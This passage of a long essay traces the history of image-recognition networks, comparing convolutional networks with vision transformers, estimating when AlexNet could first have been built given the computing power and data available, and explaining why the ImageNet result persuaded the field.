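| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% | 50.79% | 52.62% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 233,000 | 16.46% | 16.40% | 17.66% | 19.29% |
| Distorted characters | 82 million | 32.86% | 32.64% | 35.89% | 36.46% |

With ReLUs, pretraining helped a little on the two smaller datasets but not on the two larger ones. With tanh units, it helped at least slightly on all four. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and pretraining became unnecessary only when better units were combined with plentiful labels, as in AlexNet.

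AlexNet's makers left out pretraining to keep their experiments simple, though they still expected it to help. In later slides, Hinton described it as unnecessary for making training work but very useful when labels are few compared with parameters. He also gave four reasons why backpropagation disappointed people in 1986: datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, the starting weights were badly chosen, and the activation function was wrong. These figures are rough guesses, since in 2012 he had said hundreds of times for data and thousands for speed. The last two reasons concern methods, and each can be corrected with a line of code.

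### Networks without convolution

Convolution was the oldest idea in AlexNet and, judging by results on CIFAR-10, one of the most valuable. However, its value depends on the amount of training data. According to *How far can we go without convolution* (2015), a fully connected network that also trained on deformed copies of the CIFAR-10 images did almost as well as a decent convolutional network.

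A much stronger test came from the transformer, which researchers had designed for text. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and gave them to a transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. The network processes the patches with an operation called self-attention. From each patch it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then replaces the patch's description with an average of all the values, using the weights

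$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys and $d$ is the length of each. A patch therefore draws most on the patches whose keys match its query, wherever they are in the picture. The design contains almost no information about which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from examples.

Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million competition pictures were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but they overtook those networks when both were trained on a private Google collection of 300 million labelled pictures. The largest transformer got 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures right on its first guess, compared with 87.54% for a convolutional network that had trained on the same collection with four times as much computing time. In tests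 on parts of the collection, a convolutional network did much better than a transformer that needed a similar amount of computing when both had 9 million pictures, but worse when they had 90 million. Some parts of the trained transformers' lower layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a convolutional filter does. With enough data, then, a network can learn much of what Fukushima and LeCun built into theirs, but in 2012 nobody had nearly enough labelled pictures for that.

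Dosovitskiy and colleagues also found that transformers needed only a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy. Later studies have cast doubt on this advantage. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a convolutional network that competed well with leading transformers by combining design choices that others had already examined separately. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) objected that many comparisons used an old convolutional design. They trained a newer one, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled pictures and compared it with published transformers trained on a 3-billion-picture version of the same collection.

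| Network | Type | Training time (chip core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The comparison slightly favours the NFNet, whose designers had optimised it for the chips used, but two very different designs reached almost the same accuracy with about the same computing time. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) also cites evidence that even the older convolutional design reaches similar accuracy with modern training procedures.

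More recent results depend on the task. *nnFoundation* (Harsy, Wald and colleagues, 2026) compared convolutional networks and transformers on three-dimensional medical scans, with the same limit on training time. Convolutional networks were better at outlining organs and finding abnormalities, where exact position matters, and transformers were better at classifying whole scans. Making the transformer about three times as large improved it substantially, but making the convolutional network seven times as large brought no consistent benefit. But in *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), larger convolutional networks did steadily better at marking what had changed between satellite pictures of the same place. The largest scored 0.85 for overlap with the true changes, against 0.83 for each of two transformers.

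Convolution is also being used again in programs that generate pictures. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that self-attention there is mostly local and that convolution can replace it without loss of quality. *DiCo* (Ai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that simply replacing self-attention with convolution made the pictures worse, because many feature maps then stayed almost inactive. After the addition of a small component that strengthens or weakens whole feature maps according to the picture's content, the network produced slightly better pictures than the standard transformer and was 2.7 times as fast.

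### Simple inventions and cheap experiments

If design details matter so little at large scale, crediting AlexNet's success to them may seem odd. The new components were also very simple. A ReLU is easier to compute than the curves it replaced, and Glorot and colleagues cite models from the 1990s that already used the same function. But it has a sharp corner and passes back no gradient when its input is negative, so a researcher might reasonably have expected it to train badly. Glorot and colleagues shared this worry and also tested a smooth version. Without pretraining, the sharp version did better on all four datasets.

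Several of AlexNet's other components did not last. Later convolutional networks replaced response normalisation with other schemes, and the NFNets have no normalisation layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used dropout when they trained on ImageNet, but not when they trained on 300 million pictures. Dropout reduces overfitting, and a network overfits much less when it trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, so its absence there does not show that it was unimportant in 2012.

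Even simple inventions can be hard to find if each attempt takes a long time. Glorot and colleagues trained 200 networks to draw a single graph of how the share of inactive units affects accuracy. At three days per network, as in LeCun's laboratory in 1989, that would have taken more than a year and a half on one workstation. Small improvements are also hard to detect with a small test set. The test set for the 1989 postcode network had 2,007 digits, so its error rate of about 5% was uncertain by about half a percentage point, and an improvement as small as the one from overlapping pooling would have been too small to detect. With 150,000 test pictures, AlexNet's error rate was uncertain by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

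Methods research still takes a great deal of computing power. Each of the teams that developed training methods for Harsy and colleagues had about 25,000 GPU-hours, twice what it took to train the final transformer. The inventions behind AlexNet thus came partly from faster computers and larger datasets, and counting them as a separate cause overstates the role of ideas. But computers and data did not produce them automatically. AlexNet's rivals had access to both but were not training neural networks, so they did not look for better ways to train them.

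Smith and colleagues concluded that computing power and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network, meaning one that is expressive enough and lets slopes pass stably through its layers. Glorot and Bengio's logistic network with five hidden layers failed the second condition, and a faster computer would not have fixed that. AlexNet met both. It is less clear whether LeCun's networks of the 1990s did, since they trained well with S-shaped units, but only at small sizes.

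## Whether the breakthrough could have come earlier

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 postcode network and improved it with later methods, as if he had travelled back in time, to test how much LeCun's early networks had lacked. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* he described the exercise as partly a case study of how the field advances. It bears on whether a determined team could have built something like AlexNet years before 2012, the question that most clearly divides the four views.

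### Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 network

The network has 9,760 parameters and about 1,000 units, and it learned from 7,291 digits. Karpathy believed that the original digits no longer existed, so he took others from MNIST, shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 16 by 16, and drew 7,291 at random for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details that the 1989 paper leaves out, such as the exact pattern of connections between two layers. LeCun's network made 102 mistakes on its test digits, and Karpathy's copy made 82. Training took three days on LeCun's workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

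Karpathy then made four changes, keeping each one as he added the next. The first was to the loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. The original network had one output $y = \tanh(x)$ for each digit, with a target $t$ of 1 for the correct digit and −1 for the others, and it measured the squared error. Backpropagation then starts from the slope

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = (y - t)(1 - y^2).$$

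The second factor is almost zero when $y$ is close to −1 or 1, so a network that is confidently wrong receives hardly any correction. Karpathy used softmax probabilities instead, with the loss $E = -\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct digit $c$. The slope for each digit's score is then $p - t$, with $t$ now 1 or 0, and it stays large as long as the network is wrong. With this change, the network learned every training digit perfectly but made 87 mistakes on the test digits, so it was clearly overfitting.

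Second, Karpathy switched to a newer optimiser, AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter and shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Third, he shifted the training digits at random by up to one pixel and raised the number of passes through them from 23 to 60. Finally, he added dropout, replaced the tanh units with ReLUs, and trained for 80 passes.

| Network | Training digits | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
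|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| + new loss function | 7,291 | 87 |
| + new optimiser | 7,291 | 72 |
| + shifted digits | 7,291 | 43 |
| + dropout and ReLUs | 7,291 | 32 |
| Reproduction with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
| All four changes with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

The four changes removed about 60% of the errors without adding data or slowing the finished network. Most of the gain came from shifting the digits and dropout, both of which reduce overfitting. Neither ReLUs nor extra passes helped much when Karpathy tried them alone on the original design.

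Seven times as much data alone cut the errors by about a third, from 82 to 54, while better methods alone cut them to 32. If these gains were independent, combining them would leave 82 × (32/82) × (54/82) ≈ 21 errors, close to the 24 that Karpathy found. Better methods helped more than extra data on this task, but using both left fewer errors than using either alone.

Both also required more computing time. With 80 passes, LeCun's workstation would have needed ten to twelve days instead of three. The run with 50,000 digits and no new methods made 100 passes, or 5 million presentations instead of 168,000. This would have taken the workstation about three months, so more labelled digits would have been of limited use in 1989 without a faster computer.

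Karpathy did not try a larger network, because it would have taken longer to read each digit. But after the fourth change he was running out of easy improvements, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer. LeCun's group built bigger networks in the 1990s. LeNet-4, which used neither dropout nor ReLUs, had an error rate of 1.1% on full-size digits, about the same as Karpathy's best of 1.2%.

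The experiment has several weaknesses. Chance can easily change a count of about 80 errors by nine, so the rise to 87 is no evidence of a real difference and the fall to 72 is very weak evidence. Karpathy also saw the test score after every change, which may have made the later results look better than they should. The substitute digits were not equivalent to the originals, since his copy of LeCun's network made 45 mistakes on its training digits and the original made only 10. The steps are easy to check, however, because Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* offers them as exercises for students.

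A more serious limitation is that results on ten kinds of digit are a poor guide to results on a thousand kinds of object. Karpathy himself notes that some later inventions, such as the residual connection (a shortcut that carries a layer's input past it), matter only in much larger networks. Cutting the error rate on digits from 4% to 1.6% with later methods also would not have impressed vision researchers at the time, who considered digits a toy problem.

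### Computers fast enough to train AlexNet

Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations, at an average of about a trillion per second. The fastest computers had reached that speed about 15 years earlier.

Some researchers had tried neural networks on a supercomputer as early as 1989. In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11*, Witbrock and Zagha (1989) wrote that a typical training run for a small speech-recognition task had taken them about a week. They thought a program several orders of magnitude faster might allow a "worthy attack" on general speech. IBM let them use the GF11, an experimental machine with 566 processors, and they expected it to train more than a billion connections per second. At a billion per second, AlexNet's training would have taken 2.6 years. However, AlexNet's 60 million parameters would not have fit in memory, because their program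 kept a copy of the whole network on every processor, and each processor had room for only about half a million numbers.

In December 1996, ASCI Red became the first computer to exceed a trillion operations per second, with three-quarters of the machine running. According to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, it then led the ranking of the world's fastest computers for three years. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* reports that it cost $55 million and was built to simulate nuclear weapons. The previous record-holder, at 368 billion operations per second, would have taken a little over two weeks to train AlexNet.

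The table compares ASCI Red with cheaper machines. The training times assume each machine ran at a third of its peak speed, as OpenAI assumed for the GPUs that trained AlexNet. Prices are those of the time and, for GPUs, cover only the cards.

| Machine | Year | Price | Peak speed (billion FLOP per second) | One training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loki, a cluster of 16 PC processors | 1996 | $50,000 | 3.2 | 15 years |
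| ASCI Red | 1997 | $55 million | 1,800 | 10 days |
| Space Simulator, a cluster of 294 PCs | 2002 | $484,000 | 1,490 | 12 days |
| Two GeForce 8800 GTX cards | 2006 | $1,198 | 691 | 25 days |
| Two GeForce GTX 580 cards | 2010 | $998 | 3,160 | 5.5 days |

The figures for the clusters come from *The Space Simulator* (Warren, Fryer and Goda, 2003), except Loki's peak speed, which follows from its processors, the same type as ASCI Red's. The figures for the cards come from TechPowerUp's *GeForce 8800 GTX* and AnandTech's *NVIDIA's GeForce GTX 580*. The last row agrees with AlexNet's actual training time of five to six days. Krizhevsky's cards had twice the standard memory, so he probably paid more than $998.

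The price of a suitable machine fell by a factor of more than 100 between 1997 and 2002, when Los Alamos astrophysicists built the Space Simulator from ordinary PCs. A well-funded computer-vision group could have done the same. In 2000, one group trained a neural network on a similar machine called Bunyip, a cluster of 196 Pentium III processors that cost $150,913. Bunyip averaged 163 billion operations per second while training the network on 9 million examples of printed Japanese characters. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken 35 days.

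Both clusters would probably have been slower than this, because their computers had to exchange results. AlexNet updated its parameters after every 128 pictures. The Space Simulator could have done the arithmetic for 128 pictures in about 1.2 seconds, but sending 240 megabytes of parameter changes over its network would have taken at least 2.5 seconds. Training would then have taken more than a month. Copying only the convolutional layers to every computer would have reduced the traffic, since they hold just 4% of the parameters, but someone would have had to devise that method first.

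A team that already had later methods could have matched AlexNet with much less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation. With that saving, the $50,000 Loki cluster of 1996 could have done the training in about four months.

Graphics cards reduced the cost again. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006), Nvidia advertised the GeForce 8800's ability to handle calculations other than graphics when it launched the chip in November 2006, but expected to sell the cards mainly to serious gamers. Each GeForce 8800 GTX had only 768 megabytes of memory. Eight of them, for about $4,800, would have matched the memory of AlexNet's two cards and come close to their speed, but the program would have had to divide the network into eight parts.

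Programmers also needed time to learn to use the cards well. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* reports that GPUs at first made deep learning 5 to 15 times faster, and more than 35 times faster by 2012, so assuming a third of peak speed is optimistic for 2007. But by 2009, Raina and colleagues had cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. LeCun had told Krizhevsky that students in California claimed a hundredfold speed-up for convolutional networks, so LeCun knew what GPUs might do for his method.

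### Computing power that existed and computing power researchers could use

By 2012, the largest computers were far more powerful than training AlexNet required. Titan, the fastest supercomputer that year, could in principle have done all the arithmetic in little more than a minute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* examines how large a training run was possible in 2012. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs*, graphics cards of the model used for AlexNet could have trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4 for about ten times what it would cost on modern hardware. Training GPT-4 took at least 20 million times as much computation as training AlexNet.

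In 2026, MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* put the extra cost much higher. It estimates that a model needing 10²⁶ FLOP costs $105 million to train today and would have cost $12 billion in 2012, or 114 times as much. The estimates differ partly because MIT FutureTech assumes copies of the Titan supercomputer rather than gaming cards. On its figures, Titan cost about $14,000 per trillion sustained operations per second. A GTX 580 running at a third of its peak cost about $950 for the same speed, excluding the computer that housed it. This price difference helps explain why AlexNet was trained in a bedroom rather than at a national laboratory.

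But a successful run comes after many others, and Krizhevsky had time for about sixty in the year he spent adjusting AlexNet. That many runs would have occupied all of ASCI Red for about 19 months. They would have cost about $11 million, excluding electricity, if the machine's price is spread over its eight years of service. No laboratory would have spent that much on a method with so little evidence behind it.

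The pseudonymous essayist gwern describes a Catch-22 in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*. Supercomputers could have run impressive prototypes years earlier, but only with the right techniques, and finding those techniques required many failed runs on the same supercomputers. Progress therefore had to wait until people with almost no funding could afford the failed runs. Gwern concludes that deep learning could not have arrived decades earlier. Introducing convolution in the 1970s would have made little difference, and an early form of residual connections had no effect when it appeared in the 1980s.

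dynomight, in *GPT-2*, makes a similar argument about the language model of that name. The supercomputer BlueGene/L, which cost $290 million, could have done the model's estimated 10²¹ FLOP in about 41 days in 2005, or about four months at a third of its peak speed. Nobody tried, because nobody knew how to build such a model, what it would cost or whether it would be any good. The Moon landing was different, since its planners understood the physics well enough in 1961 to justify a huge investment. Dynomight suspects that people who knew only that 10²¹ FLOP was enough for a useful language model would have built one sooner than we did.

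Karpathy's results weaken gwern's Catch-22 argument as applied to AlexNet. Dropout and training on shifted images clearly improved even the tiny network of 1989, and the longest run with the original digits would have taken an ordinary workstation less than two weeks. Researchers could therefore have found some of the important techniques long before they had the computing power to train a large network. Residual connections fit the argument better, because their benefit appears only in larger networks, but AlexNet didn't use them.

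The argument is stronger as an explanation of why nobody invested. In the 1990s support vector machines recognized digits as well as carefully built convolutional networks did, so better results on digits would hardly have justified buying a supercomputer. MIT FutureTech adds that more computing power would have produced ideas sooner, because impressive results attract people and money and show which directions are promising. It also quotes Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who complained in 1990 that slow computers kept neural networks small, so at least some researchers already saw the problem.

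### When researchers could have collected a million labelled photographs

*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that neural networks could not have reached their current performance earlier, even if the data had existed, because computers were too slow. That is true of a network the size of AlexNet in the early 1990s. By 2002, however, a $484,000 cluster was fast enough, and the lack of labelled photographs was at least as serious an obstacle as computing power.

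A group with a good grant could have labelled a competition-sized set without Mechanical Turk. Li's first estimate of 19 years of work for one person was for 40,000 categories, but the competition used only 1,000. ImageNet's workers made about 550 million decisions to produce 15 million labelled pictures, or about 37 for each picture kept. At that rate, the competition's 1.2 million training pictures would have required about 44 million decisions. At Li's assumed speed of two per second, that is about 6,100 hours, or a year of full-time work for three people. If people were four times as slow, it would take twelve people a year. At $12 an hour, the labelling would have cost between $73,000 and $293,000.

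Storage was not an obstacle either. At AlexNet's 256 by 256 pixels, the pictures fill about 240 gigabytes uncompressed, which in 2002 would have fitted on three of the $83 disks in the Space Simulator. Finding the photographs would have been harder. A team would have needed about 12 million candidates, since ImageNet kept fewer than one picture in ten. Google opened its image search in 2001, but fewer people had digital cameras then, and it might have been hard to find enough pictures of rare dog breeds in particular. A determined group could perhaps have started in 2003. The job would have been much easier by 2005, when Flickr and Mechanical Turk both existed.

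### An estimate of the earliest date

The answer depends mainly on how much the imagined team knows in advance.

| What the team has | Earliest date | Main obstacle before then |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's design, a national laboratory's computer and a ready-made set of labelled pictures | 1997 | Speed of the fastest computers |
| AlexNet's design and about $1 million, but no pictures | 2003 to 2005 | Too few photographs online, price of clusters |
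| The methods of its own time and an ordinary research budget | 2008 to 2010 | Cost of failed runs |

The first case is only a limit on what was physically possible, since no such set of pictures existed in 1997. In the second case, the million dollars would cover the labelling and a cluster like the Space Simulator. The team could do between ten and thirty runs a year, which should be enough if it already knows what to build. These figures support Karpathy's doubt that any one thing could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, because even the second team needs a cluster, a labelling project and knowledge that nobody had.

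The third case is the fairest test of whether the field missed an opportunity. It assumes that a group believes in convolutional networks, collects its own pictures or uses ImageNet as soon as it appears, and spends about a year on trial and error. Nvidia's CUDA software became available in 2007, so a group that had begun collecting pictures in 2005 might have succeeded in 2008. A group that waited for ImageNet, published in 2009, might have succeeded in about 2010 at the earliest. Both dates also assume that the group would have found dropout or another way to control overfitting. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) counts missing training techniques among the obstacles of the 1990s, along with weak hardware.

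The biggest uncertainty is how large the network had to be. If a tenth of AlexNet's training compute had been enough to beat the hand-designed systems, about thirty of the Space Simulator's PCs could have done the arithmetic in 12 days, for less than $50,000. Failed runs would then have been affordable before GPUs became easy to program, and the breakthrough might have come in about 2006, depending on when enough pictures were available. But a group in 2008 would have had fewer published results to build on than Krizhevsky did, and could easily have taken two or three years to do what took him one.

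On these assumptions, the breakthrough could have come two to four years earlier, and perhaps six. Without AlexNet's makers, it would probably not have come much later than it did. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet was no more than ten years ahead of the trend in the two previous competitions. Two competitions are very little evidence for a trend, and the best hand-designed system of 2012 did no better than the best of 2011. But Schmidhuber's laboratory was already winning smaller image-recognition contests in 2011 with convolutional networks trained on GPUs, and it could have entered the ImageNet competition.

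## Why the ImageNet result changed the field when earlier results had not

Before October 2012, neural networks had beaten the established methods at recognising speech, handwritten Chinese and German traffic signs, in one case by a wider margin than AlexNet's, but most vision researchers carried on as before. Most of them changed their methods within about two years of AlexNet's win in the ImageNet competition. AlexNet was larger than the earlier networks, but its result changed the field mainly because it was achieved on ImageNet.

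### Speech recognition from 2009

A speech recogniser of the 2000s treated a sentence as a chain of hidden states, each standing for a short piece of a speech sound. For every slice of the recording, a statistical model built from bell curves estimated how likely each state was to produce that sound. The new systems kept the chain but gave this job to a neural network with several layers. Such a network estimates the probability of each state given the sound, which is the wrong way round for the chain, so the program converts its output with Bayes' rule:

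$$p(\text{sound}\mid\text{state}) \;\propto\; \frac{p(\text{state}\mid\text{sound})}{p(\text{state})}.$$

The first success, in 2009, was on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. Hinton, Deng and colleagues warned in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that gains on TIMIT do not always carry over to large vocabularies and messier recordings. After the TIMIT success, groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM tried the method on five harder tasks. The figures are the share of words misrecognised, or of sentences for Bing.

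| Task | Hours of training speech | Older method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with far more speech) | 12.3% |

The older method needed 2,000 hours of speech and several extra processing steps to match the network's result on Switchboard. Depth accounted for much of the gain. A network with one hidden layer and 44 million parameters got 29.4% of the words wrong, which was worse than the older method. Adding neighbouring slices of sound to its input reduced the error rate to 25.7%, and spreading about the same number of parameters over seven hidden layers reduced it to 19.6%.

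This was strong evidence that deep networks could beat a mature method at speech recognition, but vision researchers could reasonably regard it as a result from another field. The networks were not convolutional, and they worked on sound that engineers had already processed heavily. Speech recognition also doesn't involve changes of viewpoint or objects partly hidden behind others.

### The contest wins of 2011

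The results from Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano were much harder to dismiss in this way, since they came from convolutional networks that classified images. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described a program that trained such networks on graphics cards, including the GTX 580 that Krizhevsky later used. Large networks ran more than 60 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. They learned by plain backpropagation, without pretraining, and set records for classifying images of digits and toys and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

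A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) averaged the predictions of several networks and improved on other groups' best results in all its tests. The table gives error rates for five of these tests.

| Test | Categories | Best result of others | Averaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 1.69% | 0.54% |
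| Scanned Chinese characters | 3,755 | 10.01% | 6.5% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | 5 | 5.00% | 2.70% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 18.50% | 11.21% |

The Chinese character dataset comes closest to ImageNet in scale. Its training set had 938,679 pictures, compared with 1.2 million in the ImageNet competition, and nearly four times as many categories. A convolutional network beat hand-designed features on this dataset eight months before AlexNet. Without the GPU program, training would have taken more than a year. But each picture showed a single character centred in a frame 48 pixels square, and a method that reads characters well may still fail to recognise a partly hidden object in a photograph.

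The best-known win was in a traffic-sign contest that ended with a final in San Jose in August 2011. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that the organisers took the pictures from about ten hours of video filmed from a car on German roads. More than 20 teams took part in the online round. In the final, the Lugano team misclassified 0.54% of the signs and LeCun's team 1.69%, while the best entry with hand-designed features misclassified 3.86%. The organisers also tested 32 volunteers, whose average error rate was 1.16%. The best of eight candidates then classified all 12,630 test pictures, with an error rate of 0.78%.

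The Lugano networks made about a seventh as many errors as the best hand-designed entry, while AlexNet made more than half as many as its nearest rival. The ratio of errors therefore doesn't explain why computer vision changed course after AlexNet rather than after the Lugano result in 2011.

There are good reasons why the road-sign result did not change the field. Road signs are flat and designed to be easy to tell apart. Stallkamp and colleagues were struck that a very simple linear classifier got 95.68% right, and they pointed out that convolutional networks needed far more computation. The competition was also modest. The best hand-designed entry used features that the organisers had supplied for people without a background in image processing, so the contest showed little about what leading vision laboratories could have done.

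CIFAR-10 contains real photographs, but they are only 32 pixels square, and vision researchers considered it a toy dataset. Large networks also had little advantage on it. In 2011, Cireşan and colleagues increased the number of feature maps per layer from 100 to 300, and the error rate fell only from 20.3% to 19.5%. Using 400 maps did not lower it further. A reader could have concluded from these results that bigger networks were hardly worth building.

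### The dispute over credit

In the essay *2011*, Schmidhuber (2021) calls the Lugano network DanNet, after Dan Cireşan, and argues that it set off the revolution usually credited to AlexNet. By his count, it won four contests in a row before AlexNet appeared, on Chinese handwriting and traffic signs in 2011 and on segmenting microscope images and detecting dividing cells in breast-cancer tissue in 2012. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he had already described the ImageNet winner as a variant of his team's design. He also objects that the AlexNet paper did not cite Fukushima's use of rectified linear units in 1969 or a 1990 forerunner of dropout, and adds that neither technique was really needed to win vision contests.

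Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cited both of Cireşan's reports, mentioning the near-human result on digits and comparing their own two-GPU layout to Cireşan's "columns". The citations rebut any suggestion that they concealed Cireşan's work, but not the complaint about Fukushima and dropout.

Schmidhuber has a strong case on priority. The Lugano and AlexNet teams both trained convolutional networks on GPUs by backpropagation alone, used max pooling, enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, and averaged the predictions of several networks. His claim that the newer techniques were unnecessary is weaker. Each network in the traffic-sign entry had about 1.5 million parameters, counted from its published layout. AlexNet had 40 times as many and overfitted substantially without dropout. The Lugano team did not enter the ImageNet competition, so nobody knows how an enlarged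 DanNet would have done there.

The first result is also not necessarily the one that changes people's minds. Schmidhuber's own survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), counts traffic signs among the "important limited visual domains" in which networks could rival people by 2011, and the rest of the field cared about those limits. He can fairly reply that DanNet had little time to persuade other researchers. His team presented its results at CVPR, the main vision conference, in July 2012, and AlexNet won three months later, so nobody can tell how many DanNet would have persuaded by itself.

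### What the ImageNet competition added

In the ImageNet competition, every team could train on the same pictures, and the organisers kept the labels of the test pictures secret. A team that used only the supplied pictures could not owe its win to a better private collection. The secret labels also prevented teams from using test scores to decide when to stop training. The Lugano team could have done this in 2011 with the MNIST digits, whose test labels are public. Their best network had an error rate of 0.35% on the test digits, but they could have reported 0.27% by stopping when the test score was best. They gave both figures and based their claim on the first, but when test labels are public, readers have to trust each team to be as careful.

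The traffic-sign contest also shared its data and compared methods on a common test, so these rules cannot fully explain ImageNet's influence. The field also accepted ImageNet's task as real. It used ordinary photographs from a thousand categories, and sceptics such as Malik had asked for results on this kind of data.

The ImageNet competition had also given the established method a fair test. Groups with long experience of hand-designed features, including Oxford and Xerox, entered systems they had built for it. In 2012, the competition's third year, their best result was no better than the year before. This made the ImageNet result harder to explain away than the traffic-sign result, where a vision researcher could say that no strong group had competed.

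### The Florence workshop and R-CNN

Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at a workshop in Florence, during the European Conference on Computer Vision. A researcher who spoke anonymously to Cardon and colleagues remembered a packed room in which leading figures objected that the method could not work for recognising objects in other settings. In this account, somebody asked whether the network's answer would stay the same if the picture moved, Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. The researcher was recalling the event more than five years later, and the story is plainly exaggerated in places, for example in making Krizhevsky seem about 17.

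Convolution and pooling are supposed to make a network tolerant of shifts, but the Lugano team found in 2011 that this built-in tolerance was not enough. When they also trained on copies of the CIFAR-10 pictures shifted by up to 5%, the error rate fell from 28.9% to 20.3%. AlexNet also trained on shifted pictures, so its tolerance came partly from its design and partly from its data.

Malik, who was also there, recalled that everyone was impressed but people doubted how general the result was. A network that could name the main object in a photograph might be no use for finding several objects and marking where they were. Others wondered whether the result was so fragile that no other group could repeat it.

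Ross Girshick and colleagues at Berkeley, with Malik among them, tested the first doubt on PASCAL VOC, the field's leading test of object detection. A program has to draw a box around each object and name what is inside. The box $B$ counts as correct if it overlaps the true box $T$ well enough:

$$\frac{\text{area}(B \cap T)}{\text{area}(B \cup T)} > 0.5.$$

Their system, R-CNN, uses an older algorithm to propose about 2,000 regions where an object might be. It stretches or squeezes each region to the size that AlexNet expects and runs the network on it. They first trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it to PASCAL's much smaller set of pictures. R-CNN takes 4,096 numbers from the layer below the network's final scores, and a separate support vector machine for each category, such as bicycles, uses them to decide whether the region contains an object of that category.

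On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7% on a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. An earlier system that used the same kind of region proposals with hand-designed features had scored 35.1%. The two systems were otherwise largely similar, so most of the difference must come from the learned features. On ImageNet's own detection task, Russakovsky and colleagues report 31.4% for R-CNN against 22.6% for the 2013 winner, although R-CNN used extra training data.

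R-CNN was also persuasive because it kept the region proposals and support vector machines that vision researchers already knew how to use, and replaced only the features. A laboratory could adopt a convolutional network without abandoning everything else it had built.

The next two competitions removed the doubt about whether the result could be repeated. Most entries in 2013 used convolutional networks, and in 2014 almost all teams did. The table gives the organisers' error rate of 16.4% for AlexNet, which excludes the two networks trained on extra images.

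| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

AlexNet cut the error rate by the most percentage points, but GoogLeNet and ResNet each removed a larger share of the remaining errors. In 2014 a second team's network, VGG, came close behind GoogLeNet with an error rate of 7.3%, so two groups had independently more than halved AlexNet's error rate within two years. If progress had stalled at 16%, hand-designed systems might have had time to catch up. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, ResNet was the first program to beat a trained person's error rate of about 5%, and the organisers retired the classification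 contest after 2017, when it had little left to measure.

### How large the jump was

AI Impacts measured AlexNet's lead by asking how many years of earlier progress it was worth. The calculation divides the improvement of 2012 by the improvement of the year before, then subtracts the one year that had passed anyway:

$$\frac{25.8 - 16.4}{28.2 - 25.8} - 1 \approx 3\ \text{years}.$$

This calculation treats every percentage point of error as equally hard to remove, which is doubtful, since going from 2% to 1% is much harder than going from 50% to 49%. Using the logarithm of the error rate instead gives a jump of 4 years, and using its reciprocal gives 6. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, and AlexNet was not one by these figures.

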